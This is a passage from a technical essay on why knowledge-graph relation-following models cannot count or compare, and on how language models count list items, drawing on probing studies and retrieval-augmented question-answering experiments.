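which contains every $y$ for which some $z$ exists such that D directed $z$ and $z$ stars $y$. In an earlier paper, *Differentiable Representations For Multihop Inference Rules*, Cohen, Sun and colleagues (2019) write "who has directed a movie written by Christopher Nolan?" in the same form. Database theorists call this a conjunctive query, because it is a list of conditions that must all hold.

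Adding facts can only add answers to a conjunctive query, a property called monotonicity. Schweikardt, Schwentick and Segoufin (2011) state it as a theorem in *Database theory*, a handbook chapter on query languages. It is easy to see in the follow formula, where all the numbers are zero or positive. With the relation weights held fixed, a new triple can raise an entry in the output but cannot lower one, so any entity the hops reached before is still reached.

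The question "Which of D's films was the most expensive?" breaks this rule. If D makes a third film, F3, for 20 million, the correct answer changes from F2 to F3, so adding facts has removed an answer. Adding facts cannot remove anything from the set that a chain of hops reaches. Cohen and colleagues open their 2020 paper with a question of this type, about Tarantino's most recent film, as an example of what a knowledge base should answer. The follow operation can find all his films but cannot pick out the latest.

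Rigel returns the entity with the highest weight, but in the original example the weights, like the set, cannot distinguish the films by budget. Swapping F1 with F2, A with C, and 8 million with 12 million leaves the list of eight triples unchanged. Any chain of hops from D must therefore give F1 and F2 equal weights, whatever relations it follows, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The weights do handle one kind of superlative. For "Which actor appeared in the most films by D?", the correct answer, B, has the highest weight because the entries count paths.

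Monotonicity does not rule out every question about quantity. "Does F1 have at least two actors?" is monotone, because new facts can change the answer from no to yes but never the reverse. Merging A and B into a single node, AB, shows that hops cannot express this question either. The triples (F1, stars, A) and (F1, stars, B) become one triple, (F1, stars, AB). Every path through A or B now runs through AB, so the answer to a yes-or-no question made of hops cannot change from yes to no. But F1 now has only one actor, so the answer to "at least two" does change from yes to no. The weights would not answer the question either, because two paths from D to actors could mean two actors in one film or one actor in two films.

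The same argument applies to systems that combine sets of entities by intersection and union as well as following relations. A mapping that may merge nodes but keeps every triple is called a homomorphism. *Homomorphism Preservation on Quasi-Wide Classes* (2008) notes that homomorphisms preserve every formula built from facts with "and", "or" and "there exists", so these systems cannot express "at least two" either. Benjamin Rossman proved a converse, which *An Improved Homomorphism Preservation Theorem From Lower Bounds in Circuit Complexity* (2016) restates. On finite structures, any yes-or-no property in first-order logic that all homomorphisms preserve can be written as such a formula.

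Expressing "at least two" requires a way to say that two entities differ. Schweikardt and colleagues give the example of opera singers, where a conjunctive query can test whether an artist performs in at least two theatres only if it can also include the condition that the theatres differ. Removing *Pulp Fiction* from its own list of "other films" requires the same kind of condition, so the 14 points on MetaQA give some idea of how much performance can drop without it.

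Each question below needs something that the rows above it do not supply.

| Question about D's films | What it needs beyond following relations |
|---|---|
| Who acted in both F1 and F2? | intersection |
| Did at least two actors appear in F1? | a test that two entities differ |
| Which film cost more, F1 or F2? | a comparison of values |
| Which film was the most expensive? | comparison and negation: no other film by D cost more |
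| How many actors appeared? | counting |
| How much more did F2 cost than F1? | subtraction |

Counting needs its own row because even negation does not provide it. Relational algebra, the classic set of database operations, includes union and difference, which is a form of negation, yet Schweikardt and colleagues report that it cannot express the query "Which artist performed in more operas than any other?" It can count up to a fixed limit, for example by using three variables for singers and requiring them all to differ. But each formula has a fixed length, and a count can be arbitrarily large.

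One proof of this uses random databases. As the databases grow, the answer to any yes-or-no question in relational algebra that names no particular value becomes either almost always yes or almost always no. The number of operas is even in about half of the databases, so no such question can test whether it is even.

Practical query languages therefore add counting as a separate feature. Libkin, in *Expressive Power of SQL*, lists three things that set SQL, the standard language for tables, apart from relational algebra: aggregate functions such as COUNT and AVG, grouping, and arithmetic. He shows the difference with a four-line SQL query that tests whether one table has more rows than another, which logicians had long before proved to be impossible in first-order logic. (If a knowledge graph stores a number as a fact, one hop can of course reach it, but then someone else has done the counting.)

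### Adding intersection, union and difference

Oliya and colleagues knew that following relations was not enough, and in 2021 they listed intersection, union, count, minimum and maximum as operations they were working to add. Sen, Saffari and Oliya added intersection first, in *Expanding End-to-End Question Answering on Differentiable Knowledge Graphs with Intersection* (2021).

Sen, Saffari and Oliya give the example "Who did Natalie Portman play in Star Wars Episode II?". One chain of hops leads from Portman to her characters, another leads from the film to its characters, and the answer is the overlap. To find it, the model takes the smaller of the two weights at each position. For example, the cast of F1 gives A, B and C the weights 1, 1 and 0, and the cast of F2 gives them 0, 1 and 1, so only B remains. Multiplying the weights would also work, but it would shrink two weights of 0.5 to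 0.25, and they chose the minimum to avoid that.

The gain appeared where one would expect it.

| Questions | Rigel | Rigel with intersection |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP, one entity | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| WebQuestionsSP, several entities | 56.3% | 70.6% |
| ComplexWebQuestions, one entity | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| ComplexWebQuestions, several entities | 36.8% | 55.8% |

Plain Rigel scores 56.3% on questions with several entities, which looks high for a model that cannot intersect sets, but some of these questions can be answered without intersection. For example, "Who played Jacob Black in Twilight?" has the same answer without the film, because only one actor has played him. The film would matter in a question about James Bond, whom several actors have played.

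The model handles at most two entities per question, and intersection does not enable it to count. It can find the right set for "How many actors appeared in both films?", but it returns the actor, "B", rather than the number 1.

Sun, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries*, had already built EmQL, a model with a wider set of operations. It supports intersection, union, a limited form of set difference, and a filter that keeps only those members of a set that have a given relation to a member of another set. For "Who is Barack Obama's wife?", the hops lead from Obama to his marriage and then to both spouses, and a filter on gender removes Obama himself.

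EmQL represents a set in two parts. The first is the sum of its members' learned vectors, which points to the region where they lie. The second is a count-min sketch, a small table that records which entities belong. Several hash functions each assign an entity to a cell more or less at random, and EmQL adds the entity's weight to each of those cells. To look up an entity, EmQL reads all of its cells and takes the smallest value. Entities can share cells, so the value in a single cell may be too high, but taking the minimum makes such errors rare. To list the set, EmQL takes the $k$ entities whose vectors best match the sum and uses the sketch to discard those that do not belong.

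EmQL scored 75.5% on WebQuestionsSP with the filter and 65.2% without it. On MetaQA's three-hop questions, it scored 99.1%, which Sun and colleagues compare with 72.3% for the reified knowledge base. That comparison slightly favors EmQL, which removes the starting entities from its answers. A version of the reified knowledge base that also removes them scored 79.7% on three-hop questions. On two-hop questions, EmQL leads that version by only 98.6% to 95.4%.

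Difference is the only non-monotonic operation in EmQL. "Who appeared in F1 but not in F2?" returns A, and adding the triple (F2, stars, A) removes that answer. Sun and colleagues describe their support for difference as very limited, and EmQL has no general negation. Its unions also work only for similar entities. The midpoint of a set containing a kangaroo and an ashtray is close to neither, so a search around it may miss both.

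Set size is the more serious problem for counting. EmQL assumes sets of fewer than about 100 members. On MetaQA it retrieves 100 candidates at each step, and for WebQuestionsSP Sun and colleagues trimmed the graph so that no subject has more than 100 objects for any one relation. This limit matters little for hits@1, but a counting step added to EmQL would miscount many larger sets because some members would already be missing.

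### Adding numerical values

All these models treat 12 million as just another label. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning over Entities and Numerical Values* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) represents numbers differently from entities. Its Number Reasoning Network keeps entities as vectors but represents a set of values as a probability distribution, so it can estimate values missing from the graph. The network adds three kinds of step to relation following. An attribute projection goes from entities to their values, a numerical projection goes from those values to related ones, such as all larger values, and a reverse attribute projection goes from values back to the entities that have them.

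To answer "Which film cost more, F1 or F2?", such a model could go from F1 to its budget of 8 million, then to all values above 8 million, and then to every film with one of those budgets. Intersecting those films with {F1, F2} leaves F2. Bai and colleagues report that, on numerical questions over three graphs, the network consistently improved three existing methods for representing queries. The network also starts from a formal query, so a separate step would have to translate the question into one.

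The network still cannot answer superlative questions, because its queries use only "and", "or" and "there exists". Starting from the budgets of all D's films, the step to larger values returns everything above *at least one* of them. With two films, this happens to give the right answer, F2. With F3 added at 20 million, it gives F2 and F3, which is every film except the cheapest. One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. The question is which cities are at a higher latitude than Japanese cities, but the formula matches any city further north than some Japanese city, even one only slightly north of the southernmost.

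Combining this comparison with EmQL's set difference would solve the problem in principle, because one could take all of D's films and subtract those that cost less than another of D's films. But each model has only one of these two operations.

The network's arithmetic consists of fixed relations between two values, such as one being twice the other. It can search for states with less than half of California's population, but it can't subtract one budget from another, because subtraction involves three values (the two budgets and their difference). The final answer must also be an entity, so the network could not return 4 million or a count of 3 even if it had computed them.

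## Counting items already in the prompt

Relation following can reach the actors A, B and C, but it cannot return the number 3. A language model can write a number, so an obvious remedy is to put the retrieved facts in its prompt and have it count them. This works only if the model can count items in its prompt. The earlier test with an activity log does not show whether it can, because the model also had to classify every entry. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using lists in which every item should be counted.

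### Identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested the simplest version of the task. They gave 205 language models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurs. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single integer. The sequences started at one letter and grew by one each time. Models had one attempt at each length, and only the exact number was correct. Many models can run with or without thinking, and Dai and Fan tested these both ways, for a total of 296 measurements.

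They summarise each measurement as a counting capacity, which is roughly the longest sequence that a model still counts correctly more often than not. The first mistake would be a poor measure, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model went on to count some longer sequence correctly. Instead, Dai and Fan look for the cut that best divides a model's results into a mostly correct part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose they test lengths 1 to $n$, and the model gets $c_1$ of the first $k$ lengths right and $c_2$ of the other $n-k$. With $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, the log-likelihood of a cut at $k$ is

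$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2).$$

The counting capacity is the $k$ that gives the highest value, provided that $p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_2$. A model that is right at every length up to 50 except 30, and wrong at every length from 51 to 70, still has a capacity of 50 because the single error at 30 has little effect.

The median capacity was 50, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with thinking. Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity, which is about five items for a model with a capacity of 50.

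Newer models were only slightly better overall. The median was 44 for models released in 2025 and 56 for those released in 2026. Some models did much worse than their predecessors. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 with thinking, and Opus 4.7 reached 156. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, too little to explain this drop.

Past the limit, models often still get part of the count right. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 attempts on sequences of up to 479 letters.

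The choice of symbol also matters. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A procedure that stepped through the items one at a time would work equally well with either separator. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between combinations accounted for only 6%. The rest was noise and effects specific to particular models, such as Sonnet's lower capacity with section signs.

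### Short lists of different items

Retrieved facts look more like a list of names than a row of identical letters. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for only the number of items. The five kinds of item were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from a mixture of languages, and random strings of letters and digits. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, with 20 lists for each kind and length.

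Qwen 2.5 32B counted all 20 lists of ten common words correctly, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven.

| Items in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 85% | 65% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Random strings | 95% | 90% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

The model nearly always answered 12 when given eleven common words, and tended to answer 14 when given fifteen. Each percentage comes from only 20 lists, so it could easily be off by ten points or more, but the swings between percentages are much too large to be chance.

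The other models made different mistakes. The first column of figures in the next table compares accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, across all five kinds of item. The other two columns cover common words only.

| Model | Even lengths minus odd lengths | Wrong answers that were too low | Most frequent wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 points | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
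| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 points | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 points | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 points | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |

Ait Hou and colleagues sort these into types of failure: a preference for even numbers in most of the Qwen models and Gemma 27B, a few favourite middling numbers in OLMo, and undercounting in Llama. The types overlap, since Gemma, OLMo and Llama each answered too low in at least 94% of their wrong answers. Llama's advantage on odd lengths comes from the other kinds of item, because it got no list of eleven or more common words right. Still, the differences are consistent enough that a classifier could identify which of the seven models had produced a batch of 40 wrong answers 93% of the time, compared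 with 14% by chance. The differences don't depend only on who made the model, since the smaller Gemma 2 9B lacked the preference for even numbers.

The meaning of the items can also affect accuracy. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, 2026) tested four models on lists of cities, people's names, street addresses, phone numbers, chemicals and emojis, without duplicates or irrelevant items. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest kind of item than on the hardest. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The published figures are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists per kind. If so, a gap of up to about 14 points among six kinds could be due to chance, and only the results for o3 and Claude are convincing.

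Putting tags around every item barely changed the gaps for o3 and Claude, so these models could probably already identify where one item ends and the next begins. Three of the four models were also better at adding such tags themselves than at counting the items.

### A correct count inside a wrong answer

A language model processes its prompt in a stack of layers. At every token, each layer updates a vector, a long list of numbers that holds the model's intermediate results. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these vectors to test whether they contain some quantity. For a vector $\mathbf{h}$, the probe predicts the count

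$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b.$$

Researchers choose $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to fit examples with known counts, then test the formula on examples they held back. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction in which $\mathbf{h}$ moves as the count rises. The probe is outside the model and does not affect its answer.

Ait Hou and colleagues used 520 lists of common words to fit probes that predict the number of words in a list from the vector each model uses to produce its answer. On lists that a model had counted wrongly, the probe's rounded prediction was right 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 32B on eleven-word lists, the probe was right 85% of the time and the model 5%.

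A probe can predict the count from something that only correlates with it. Each common word in the published examples is a single token, so the count can be predicted from the length of the prompt. The probe also does not capture quantity in general. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one to lists of up to ten words, it predicted about ten for every longer list.

Dai and Fan separated count from length by scattering target items among other items. In six open-weight models, they could read count and length along different directions. Their probe recovered the exact count more often than the model answered correctly, but only in three of the six. The evidence that models contain a correct count their answers don't reflect is therefore strong when every item in the list counts, but weaker when the model has to pick out the target items.

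#### Garcia's explanation

If the count is there, something must keep it from reaching the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, looks for the obstacle in the last step of the computation. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final vector $\mathbf{h}$ with a vector $\mathbf{u}$ that belongs to that token:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}.$$

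If $\mathbf{u}$ for the digit "3" is perpendicular to the count direction $\mathbf{w}$, then moving $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{w}$ leaves the score of "3" unchanged. Garcia measured the angle with the cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The cosine between the count direction and a digit's $\mathbf{u}$ never exceeded 0.032 in absolute value. He concludes that the models hold the count in a form that the digit scores do not reflect.

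He tested this on Qwen3-8B with questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Retraining only the vectors of the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the answer had to be one of those digits. When the model could write freely, the same change gave 0% accuracy. Adapting the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to 83.1%.

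That success suggests that the angle is not the main obstacle. After the attention layers were adapted, the model usually answered correctly, even though the count direction was still almost perpendicular to the digits (the average cosine was 0.007, down from 0.009). Small cosines are also expected by default, since two unrelated directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Garcia measured these cosines at an early layer, and later layers can carry the count to the answer in another form. His results fit better with another explanation he describes, that the model fails to move the count to the right place.

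#### One fix, different models

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traces the miscount to a late layer. He asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8. He then converted the vector at each layer into token scores to see which number scored highest. Just before the fourteenth of the model's 16 layers, the highest-scoring number was 12. That layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, changed it to 8.

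The leading number before the block was also wrong, so the block replaced one wrong answer with another. Venkatesh describes this as overwriting a correct count. A probe could read the correct count at that layer, but it was not the leading number. Two other small models showed similar late changes, and two counted the apples correctly.

If late layers spoil a good count, weakening or reversing their effect should help. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5. On odd-length lists that the models had miscounted, this corrected about 20% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% from Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 5.5% from Gemma 2 27B, even though Gemma also did worse on odd lengths. Even for Qwen, the change made more answers wrong than it corrected, 182 against 84 in total.

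They also tried pushing the vector towards its average for the correct count. This corrected up to 28% of Gemma's errors, but accuracy fell to 35% on a sample of lists that Gemma had previously counted correctly. Garcia's more successful method trains the model on counting, so it does not show that all these models share one fault. Models can evidently give similar wrong answers for different internal reasons.

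### Tokenization and diluted attention

Two older explanations place the problem earlier, in how the model reads the list. One is tokenization. A model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens rather than ten letters, which makes its letters hard to count. If this explanation also holds for lists, items with more tokens should be harder to count.

The new tests mostly contradict that prediction. The random strings used by Ait Hou and colleagues take about four times as many tokens as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 points. Random strings are also more distinctive, which may have helped. But Venkatesh's lists of apples were ten tokens long, one per word, and three of his five models still miscounted them. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave all six kinds of list the same number of tokens, the differences between kinds remained. Dai and Fan found that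 tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation within models in their main comparison, although the figure was 20% among six open-weight models. Tokenization matters for counting letters inside words but explains little about counting whole items.

The other explanation is that attention becomes diluted. When a model gathers information from earlier text, it gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose it gives equal weight to each of $n$ items and to one marker at the start of the list. The items' combined share is $n/(n+1)$, and adding one more item raises it by

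$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

Going from three items to four raises the share by 0.05. Going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.008, and from 50 to 51 by less than 0.0004. The difference between neighbouring counts soon becomes too small to detect reliably.

Dilution would make accuracy decline steadily as lists get longer, so it cannot explain why Qwen 2.5 32B scores 5% on eleven words and 75% on twelve. In Venkatesh's test, the models that counted ten apples correctly spread their attention over the list about as evenly as those that did not.

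It does better when the items are scattered through a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records, each giving a city's audit score, in passages from Paul Graham's essays. When models answered directly, the parts of the attention mechanism that located records spread their weight over most of them at once. Even in passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 models or pairs of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

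Shan and colleagues measured the distance between the average vectors for neighbouring counts in passages of about 10,000 tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the distance was about 18 times smaller for counts of eight to ten than for counts of one to three. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was about nine times smaller. The simple formula above gives a factor of about 13. The formula's single marker is an arbitrary choice, so the close match is partly luck, but dilution does predict this kind of shrinkage.

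### Why writing the items out helps

Thinking did not help models much in counting identical letters, although it might let them start again and go through the items one by one, as a person can. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Seven models gained more than half their original capacity, and two lost more than a third. Sixteen reached their output limit, but quadrupling that limit for them would raise the median change only from zero to one item.

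Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible working, though some companies publish only a summary of the working, so part of it may be missing. In 247 traces, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence or a numbered list, and in effect counted that instead of the prompt. Many of these lists stopped at a round number. One ran to 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

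Counting is hard because nothing links a written number to a place in the sequence. After writing "37", a model cannot look up the thirty-seventh "a", because it looks like every other "a". In a list of cities, a model that has just written "Beijing" can find Beijing in the prompt and move on to the next city. Dai and Fan tested this with long tasks whose steps can be told apart. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 letters, could follow a chain of about 300 links from one word to another and keep a running total through at least 320 additions and subtractions.

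Models count distinct items much more accurately when they write them out first. Ait Hou and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B lists of 10 to 15 items and asked them to write out the items before giving the number. The models scored between 97% and 100%. When OLMo had to answer directly, it got none of the common-word lists of those lengths right.

Shan and colleagues tried the same approach on records buried in passages of about 10,000 tokens. They switched off the built-in thinking mode and told the models to write one unnumbered bullet point per record, then the total. A response counted as a success only if it gave the right total and listed every record exactly once, in the right order and format. With one to ten records per passage, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 297 of 300 inputs and Gemma-4-E4B on 229.

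Small error rates build up here as they do when a model recalls a whole set from memory. Gemma's average accuracy of 76% on lists of one to ten records corresponds to handling each record correctly about 95% of the time, which would mean 60% accuracy on lists of ten. Qwen3-8B handles each record correctly about 99.8% of the time.

When a model writes a list, its attention concentrates on the next record rather than spreading over all of them. In one example from Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, about 90% of the weight that one part of the attention mechanism gave to records went to the record the model was about to write.

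The model also keeps track of its position in a list, even without numbers. Shan and colleagues copied the internal vectors from a later bullet point, such as the sixth, into the one before it. Qwen then skipped a record and continued as if it had reached the later point in 25 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. The copied vectors also encode the record's content, so the test does not isolate a counter.

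Once the model has written the list, it relies on it for the total. Shan and colleagues erased either the records in the prompt or the written list from the models' internal state just before the final number. Qwen3-8B still gave the right total for 91 of 100 inputs when the records were erased, but for only 12 when the list was erased. For Gemma, the figures were 62 and 30, compared with 79 when nothing was erased.

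Turning on thinking does not guarantee these gains. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes out its reasoning before answering, yet it did about as badly on odd lengths as Qwen 2.5 32B. It was also less accurate on common words overall, scoring 45% to Qwen 2.5 32B's 70%. More reasoning effort barely changed o3's accuracy on the lists of cities, names and chemicals. An instruction to list every item is more specific than turning on thinking, and a reader can check the result.

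### From test lists to retrieved facts

A model with a counting capacity of 50 can still count more than 50 actors, films or prizes retrieved from a knowledge graph, because they have names and the model can list them and find its place again. The list-counting results from Ait Hou and colleagues are closer to the real task. They show that a model can miscount a dozen items when it has to answer immediately, but the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest models measured by Dai and Fan can count hundreds of identical letters, and would probably count most lists of a dozen names correctly without writing them out. Some caution is needed because counting accuracy depended on the kind of item even when the items were distinct, and this effect was largest in o3.

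Retrieved facts add two difficulties that most of these tests leave out. The first is irrelevant material. A search of the small graph about director D could return the two budgets along with the casts, and the model would have to ignore the budgets. When Dai and Fan mixed the letters to be counted with others, six open-weight models answered only 10% to 48% of the questions correctly, even though the counts were far below the models' usual limits. The two models that counted Venkatesh's ten apples correctly failed when he replaced the fifth with a banana and asked how many apples there were.

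The other difficulty is repetition. Actor B appears in both of D's films but should be counted once, and none of these studies tests whether a model would do that. Their lists of items contain no duplicates, and in their letter sequences every repeat counts. Asking the model to write each name only once turns the problem back into one that models handle well, provided it notices that B is already on the list.

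## Giving a language model the facts found by relation following

In a counting test, a language model gets a clean list, but a question-answering system has to find the list first, which relation following does well. In *Knowledge Graph-augmented Language Models for Complex Question Answering*, Sen, Mavadia and Saffari (2023) therefore used Rigel to choose facts from Wikidata and a language model to answer questions using those facts.

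### From weighted triples to a prompt

The follow formula gives every triple a weight. Rigel on its own uses these weights only to reach the next set of entities, but Sen, Mavadia and Saffari also use them to choose triples for the language model's prompt. Rigel predicts relations for up to two hops, and the system writes the ten highest-weighted triples from each hop into the prompt as text, followed by the question.

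For "How many actors appeared in D's films?", a well-trained Rigel would supply the two *directed* triples and all four *stars* triples. The language model would have to count B only once, even though B appears twice. It could also compare budgets because, unlike Rigel, it can read "12 million" as a number.

The researchers trained Rigel separately on each of four question sets: WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, Mintaka and LC-QuAD, whose questions are machine-generated. They used the language models without further training: three sizes of Flan-T5, two of T0, OPT 13B and AlexaTM 20B, all small and old by current standards. Each model also answered with no facts, and with ten random facts about the entities in the question. The random facts are a useful control because a model may improve just from seeing text about the right topic.

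Language models scored higher with Rigel's facts than with no facts in all 28 combinations of model and question set, with an average relative gain of 83%. The largest relative gains came from very low starting scores. Flan-T5 Small, for example, rose from 3.9% to 15.7% on LC-QuAD, a relative gain of 301%. The average gain was about 13 percentage points overall and about 6 on Mintaka. On LC-QuAD, Rigel alone scored 27.9%, higher than any of the language models given its facts.

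The Mintaka results by question type, averaged over the seven models, show where the facts helped.

| Question type | No facts | Random facts | Rigel's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 12.4% | 13.0% | 22.7% |
| Generic | 27.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| Count | 27.6% | 30.6% | 36.5% |
| Intersection | 31.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Ordinal | 15.4% | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| Superlative | 17.1% | 17.4% | 19.3% |
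| Difference | 19.3% | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| Yes/no | 53.2% | 43.3% | 52.1% |
| Comparative | 56.8% | 55.0% | 55.1% |

(The individual models' scores give slightly different averages from the published ones, for example 26.9% and 36.1% for count questions with no facts and with Rigel's.)

Comparative questions show no gain because of how Rigel is trained. To answer "Who is older, The Weeknd or Drake?", the language model needs two dates of birth. But Rigel learns only from the answer, Drake, and many paths through the graph lead to Drake without passing through a date, so training does little to teach it to retrieve the dates. Count questions probably avoid this problem, because Mintaka names the things being counted, so the relation that leads to them is also the one the language model needs.

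### The Central Powers and *The Hobbit*

In one example, Flan-T5 XXL was asked how many countries were in the Central Powers alliance in the First World War. It answered 6 when given no facts, 2 when given random facts, and 4, the correct number, when given Rigel's facts. Rigel's top four facts name the Ottoman Empire, Bulgaria, the German Empire and Austria-Hungary as parts of the alliance. None of them contains the number 4, so Rigel appears to have found the set and the language model appears to have counted it, as intended.

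The language model can also find the right answer when the search is imprecise. When T0 was asked where the author of *Pet Sematary* went to college, it received two facts about Stephen King's education, with his high school ranked first, and correctly chose the University of Maine.

But a bad set of facts can also spoil an answer that the model would otherwise get right. When asked for the first book in the *Lord of the Rings* series, T0 correctly answered *The Fellowship of the Ring* both with no facts and with random ones. Rigel then supplied a chain of facts about which book follows which, beginning with "*The Fellowship of the Ring* follows *The Hobbit*", and T0 switched its answer to *The Hobbit*. That is a sensible reading of the chain, since *The Hobbit* is its earliest book and no fact says which books belong to the series.

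The wording of the prompt affects how much a model relies on such facts. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, described the facts to GPT-3 as "meaningful to answer the question". When they changed this to "might be meaningful", accuracy rose from 42.8% to 51.4% on questions with badly chosen facts, and fell only from 74.2% to 72.9% where the facts included the answer.

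### Were the models counting?

Sen, Mavadia and Saffari write that the model "seems to count" the Central Powers. Their scores are weaker evidence of counting than they look, because they marked a response correct if a right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a model could score well without counting. OPT scored 25% on count questions with no facts, 51% with random facts and 49% with Rigel's. Ten random facts will seldom contain the whole set, so a model that was counting should have done much better with Rigel's.

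More likely, giving OPT any facts at all changed what it wrote. OPT tends to keep writing after it answers. In an example from Baek and colleagues, it correctly named the college that the basketball player Joakim Noah attended, then invented and answered two more questions about him. A longer response is more likely to include the right string, especially for a count question, where the answer is often a single digit.

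The results are clearer without OPT. The other six models averaged 27.2% on count questions with no facts, 27.2% with random facts and 34.0% with Rigel's facts. The right facts therefore helped by about 7 points on average, while random facts made no difference. The benefit varied widely between models. T0 3B rose from 21.3% to 40.8%, but Flan-T5 XXL, the model in the Central Powers example, fell from 33.0% to 31.3%.

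I expect some of these models sometimes counted short lists, but the experiment doesn't distinguish counting from recalling a number or guessing a small one.

 

A simple test would be to delete one of the four Central Powers facts and see whether the answer drops to 3. Baek and colleagues tried something similar on a question that required looking up a fact rather than counting. They altered the facts about the singer Alex Chilton's death, and GPT-3 changed its answer from New Orleans to Los Angeles to match. Neither paper reports such a test on a counting question.

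### Choosing facts by similarity

KAPING, a method from Baek and colleagues, uses an off-the-shelf model to turn the question and each triple about the question's entities into vectors. It then puts the ten triples closest to the question in the prompt. It doesn't need a trained retriever such as Rigel, but it retrieves only triples within one hop of those entities.

They broke down the Mintaka results for ten models, from a T5 with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

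| Mintaka questions | No facts | Random facts | KAPING's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, average of ten models | 18.8% | 27.0% | 31.9% |
| Count, GPT-3 175B | 38.6% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| Comparative, average of ten models | 65.8% | 72.5% | 70.6% |

Random facts account for 8 of the 13 points that KAPING gained on count questions. For the largest model, the total gain was 2.4 points on 378 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

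The comparative scores are close to meaningless, because a response again counts as correct if it contains the right name anywhere. A comparative question usually contains that name, so a model that repeats both options can be marked correct without choosing between them. T5 11B scored 92.8% with no facts, above the 80.7% of the far larger GPT-3 175B, and fell to 65.9% with KAPING's facts.

The count scores have a similar problem. T0 11B scored 1.6% on count questions under all three conditions, but Sen, Mavadia and Saffari measured 25% to 32% for the same model. Baek and colleagues suggest that T0's training included no counting tasks, but even guessing small numbers should beat 1.6%. Baek and colleagues had dropped questions whose answers have no name in Wikidata. This removed every yes/no question but left 378 count questions. They therefore probably scored answers by looking for the names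 of the things counted, so T0, which tends to reply briefly, would have got no credit for a bare number.

Choosing triples by similarity is particularly weak for comparison questions. To say whether LeBron James or Steph Curry has won more Most Valuable Player awards, a model needs facts about both players, but KAPING scores each triple separately and may retrieve facts about only one. The answer may also be too many hops away. Baek and colleagues could answer only 40% of Mintaka questions from facts one hop away, and 62% from two. Searching two hops barely helped, because the ten top-ranked triples included an answer for about a quarter of the questions whether the search covered one hop or two.

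### The ceiling on a count

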